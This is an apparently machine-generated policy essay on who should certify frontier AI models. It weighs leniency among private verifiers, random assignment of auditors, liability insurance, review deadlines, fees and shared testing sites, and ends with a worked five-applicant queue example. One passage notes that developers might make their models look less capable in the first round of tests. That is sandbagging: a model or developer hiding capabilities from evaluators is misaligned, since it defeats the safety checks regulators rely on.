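Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, a flat fee prevents price-cutting, but New York's garages also had fixed prices and competed on leniency instead, because drivers could still choose among them.

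Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software so that neither officials nor auditors could influence the choice. India's national audit rules of August 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025).

### Who should choose an AI company's certifier?

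The best-known plan for private AI certifiers keeps the customer's choice. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, proposed that governments set the safety results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. Competition is supposed to produce better and cheaper methods than a government agency would find. (Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a customer.)

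The non-profit Fathom has promoted a version of this plan built on independent verification organisations (IVOs), and it welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a step towards a "competitive market of independent verifiers". To address leniency, Fathom proposes that the government set one public standard and revoke the licence of any IVO whose work proves unreliable.

That threat is weak if officials learn about bad work only after a disaster. Suppose leniency earns an IVO $1 million a year in extra business, and losing its licence would cost it $20 million. If the model it passed has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that year, the IVO's expected loss is $20,000. Now suppose officials repeat one assessment in five, as the researchers did in Gujarat, and a repeat exposes leniency half the time. The expected loss rises to $2 million, twice what the IVO earns from leniency.

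The U.S. House bill would let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, but it doesn't require a minimum number of these checks. It would also protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Very large developers would still choose their own IVO, which the Institute for Law & AI considers the main flaw in all such plans.

Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat. The engineers there repeated a measurement with the same equipment, and a second team can rerun a hacking test in the same way. But two honest experts may disagree about whether a company could keep control of its next model. There may also be only two or three certifiers, and one of them may have no expertise in biology. The bill would let an IVO hand part of an assessment to a specialist, which would make random assignment more practical. Brundage and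 colleagues suggest groups of auditors for the same reason, along with standard contracts that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

Where assigning certifiers to AI providers works, the government can license more certifiers with much less risk to the standard, because a new certifier can't win customers by being lenient if providers don't choose who certifies them.

### Could insurers do the job instead?

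The Institute for Law & AI would replace IVOs with compulsory liability insurance, because insurers lose their own money when they misjudge a developer. Insurers would also have a reason to charge more for greater risks and require precautions.

This works only if the developer is legally responsible for the damage, as Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Liability and Insurance Comments*. If injured people can't claim from the developer, an insurer has nothing to pay and so has little to worry about.

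Pricing is the harder problem. Suppose one expert thinks a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, and another thinks the chance is 1 in 100,000. The expected cost to an insurer is $10 million a year on the first estimate and $100,000 on the second. Insurers won't soon learn from experience which estimate is closer, because even if each developer had a 1 per cent chance of a disaster every year, five developers would have a 78 per cent chance of getting through five years without one.

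Insurers already find ordinary AI risks hard to judge because, as CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains, they can't see which models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature. CSIS recommends licensed IVOs and government support for insurers. Under that plan, insurance would increase demand for certifiers rather than replace them.

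Insurers may also be lenient. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that they sometimes undercharge to win customers. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, recommends a single specialised insurer for catastrophic AI risks, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned.

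Having a single insurer would stop insurers from competing on leniency, but that insurer would also decide who may operate. If it were a mutual owned by three incumbents, they could quote a fourth provider a price it could not afford and justify it as caution. The law could require the mutual to admit any developer that passed the safety test and to publish how it sets prices. The government could also insure developers that the mutual refused, much as American states arrange cover for drivers whom ordinary insurers turn away.

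Investors could also price the risk, through catastrophe bonds. They put up money that they lose if a defined disaster happens, and the developer pays them a regular return for taking the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require such bonds as a condition of a licence. But large sums are expensive to tie up, even when the risk is small. If investors wanted 3 per cent a year on top of ordinary interest, $10 billion of cover would cost $300 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue could pay that, but a newcomer with $100 million could not.

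Requiring less insurance from a newcomer would help it enter, but its model could do just as much damage. Gabriel Weil points out in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that no plausible insurance policy could pay for an accident that killed a million people. Trout (2024) proposed that the government cover losses too large for private insurers and charge developers according to their risk, but acknowledged that even governments couldn't pay for an existential disaster. Insurers could therefore provide an additional careful inspection for accidents of a limited size, but a safety test is still necessary for larger ones.

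### Making reviews faster

A deadline for reviews is easy to put into law, and applicants like it. Certifiers may resist because they are blamed when a difficult file takes too long. A deadline without a penalty may achieve little. According to an official count summarised in MINT Research's *Regulation, Institutions, and Political Economy* (2026), American agencies missed 153 one-year deadlines for environmental assessments between June 2023 and June 2025.

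Automatic approval is the strongest penalty for a late certifier and the most dangerous, because the applicants who benefit have not passed the test. American drug law worked roughly this way until 1962. Automatic approval would also reward a developer for making its file slow to review. It would be safer to require a late certifier to refund its fee, and to let the applicant move to the front of another certifier's queue. Certifiers might still avoid the penalty by returning files as incomplete, so the time limit should include a few days for checking the documents.

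Hiring more reviewers shortens the wait for certification more reliably than setting a deadline. Fees can pay for them, as they did at the FDA, and a fee that rises with revenue keeps the cost from shutting out small firms. Large companies would object to paying more for the same review, though they may accept it if their own models are waiting to be certified. The money must go into a common pool, or certifiers will have a reason to please their largest clients. Fees won't shorten the wait if the legislature cuts the certifier's other funding by the same amount, or if there are no more experts to hire.

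Governments could also build testing facilities for all certifiers to share. A small certifier might have excellent biologists but no secure site and too few computers to test a frontier model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) points out that the debate has mostly focused on access to models and neglected how much data and computing power auditors need.

AI companies are reluctant to give outsiders access to their models, but secure enclaves offer a partial solution. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even its owner can't read. In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) described a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside one. Google's model and AVERI's questions both entered the enclave encrypted, so neither side saw the other's secrets, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*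 (2026). Flash-Lite is a small model, and the trial examined only its answers. Assessing how a company trains and guards its models would still require people on site. A shared facility can also become a new bottleneck if all certifiers need it at the same time.

Accepting foreign assessments would save applicants from taking the same test twice. By 2019 the FDA had agreed to rely on drug-factory inspections by the authorities of all 28 countries then in the European Union, while still deciding for itself whether to approve each drug. An American AI certifier could likewise accept the results of a British hacking test and make its own decision. Domestic certifiers would lose some work, and security officials may not trust a foreign laboratory. If a country accepts whole certificates instead of test results, developers may apply wherever the standard is lowest.

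### Sharing the burden between newcomers and incumbents

Many AI laws already reduce the duties of small companies, as the FRONTIER Act would. Revenue is a sensible basis for deciding what a company can pay, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous its model is. A better rule would set the fee by revenue and the difficulty of the test by what the model can do. A small company with a harmless model would get a short review, while one whose model could help make a biological weapon would have to put it through the full test. Start-ups facing the full test would object. The rule could fail if developers learned to make their models look less capable in the first round of tests.

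Certificates should also expire, and existing products should have to meet new standards. An incumbent whose certificate is about to run out needs a quick decision as much as a newcomer does, so it has a reason to support adding reviewers. Incumbents would prefer permanent certificates and exemptions for their old models. They can reasonably object that renewals take up reviewers' time, as in the rush that followed Europe's new medical device rules. Spreading expiry dates over several years would avoid such a rush, and reviewers could check only what had changed since the last full test.

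### If the number of places has to stay fixed

A limit on places may sometimes be justified, for example when officials release a dangerous hacking tool to only a few security companies. The government can then auction the places among firms that have passed the test, or tax the extra profit. In the model of competition with three or four AI providers, each of three firms earns $400,000 a month. Four equally good firms competing for three places would bid up to that amount for each place, and the treasury could collect $1.2 million a month. Firms would have less reason to lobby for places if they had to pay for them.

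Incumbents would resist an auction because they now hold their places for free. The greater danger is that the treasury could oppose adding places in order to keep the revenue. If officials added a fourth place, all four firms could have one without bidding, and the auction would raise nothing. New York had a similar interest in keeping taxi medallions expensive. The body that sets the number of places should therefore not receive the proceeds, and terms should be short so that buyers can't borrow against a place for decades. An auction also favours whoever can pay most, so only firms that have already passed the safety test should be allowed to bid.

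A tax would let firms keep part of the profit, but officials would have to separate scarcity rent from the reward for a better product. If they got this wrong, they could punish the company whose model is safest.

### Who writes the rules, and who counts the queue

Firms with certificates should not vote on who else can have one, as North Carolina's dentists showed. A plan by Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, would come close to giving certified firms such a vote. It calls for an AI standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Leading AI companies would pay for the body and would presumably sit on its board with independent experts and people from the open-source community, as Fortune (2026) reported.

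Certifiers still need the companies' expertise, but companies could give evidence in public without having a vote, and newcomers should have the same chance to speak. Brundage and colleagues also recommend a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors. This would make auditors more independent but also keep some qualified people out of a field that is already short of staff.

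Good statistics would make it harder to hide a deliberate shortage. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress's audit office would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity to meet demand and any barriers that keep new IVOs out. Nobody would have to act on the report, and it could miss the problem that matters most to new AI providers, since there might be enough IVOs overall while new providers waited three times as long as incumbents. The office should publish waiting times for each group and show how much of each delay was due to the applicant. Certifiers and incumbents might object that these figures reveal confidential plans, but the office could publish them a year late when there are very few applicants.

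### Five applicants and two certifiers

Suppose three incumbent AI companies and two newcomers apply for certificates on the same day. Four of their five models are safe, and the fifth, which belongs to an incumbent, would fail the test. There are two certifiers, North and South, each with one team. A review takes four months, including a month to set up a secure site.

At first the companies choose their own certifier. All three incumbents and one newcomer choose South because they have heard it is lenient. South reviews the incumbents first, so the newcomer waits 16 months. The other newcomer goes to North and gets a decision in four months.

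The government then changes the system one step at a time, keeping the test and the pass mark the same. First, it assigns each file to whichever certifier is free, in an order drawn by lot. Next, it opens a shared secure site, which removes the month of preparation. Finally, it charges fees to pay for a third team.

| System | Months until each of the five decisions | Average wait | Longest wait |
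|---|---|---|---|
| Companies choose their certifier | 4, 4, 8, 12, 16 | 8.8 months | 16 months |
| Files go to whichever certifier is free | 4, 4, 8, 8, 12 | 7.2 months | 12 months |
| The same, with a shared secure site | 3, 3, 6, 6, 9 | 5.4 months | 9 months |
| The same, with a third team | 3, 3, 3, 6, 6 | 4.2 months | 6 months |

If the third team costs $6 million a year, a charge of 0.02 per cent of revenue would cover it. Each incumbent, with $10 billion in revenue, would pay about $2 million, and each newcomer, with $100 million, would pay about $20,000.

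Accepting foreign tests could save more time, but only for companies that had taken them. If all five had, and accepting the results cut another month from each review, the longest wait would fall to four months.

A six-month deadline with automatic approval would shorten the queue, but less safely than the third team would. With two teams and no shared site, only two reviews would be complete by then. The other three companies would get certificates without a finished review, and there is a 60 per cent chance that the unsafe model would be among them. Letting the companies choose from three certifiers could also shorten the queue, but the owner of the unsafe model could then look for a certifier willing to pass it.

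The third team also leaves room to check the certifiers' work. Three teams can complete six reviews in six months, one more than the five applicants need. Officials can draw one of the five files by lot and have the other certifier repeat the review, the same 20 per cent rate as in Gujarat. If they draw one of the last two files, the repeat runs until month nine, but it doesn't delay anyone's first decision.

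The incumbents' old certificates would expire after six months, when the last decisions are due. The incumbent with the unsafe model would then have to stop selling it, whereas a grandfathering rule would let it continue. The other two incumbents would want the reviews to finish on time, so they would want the third team as much as the newcomers do. North would have to recruit that team from somewhere other than South, because hiring South's reviewers would still leave only two teams, and the last applicant would wait nine months.
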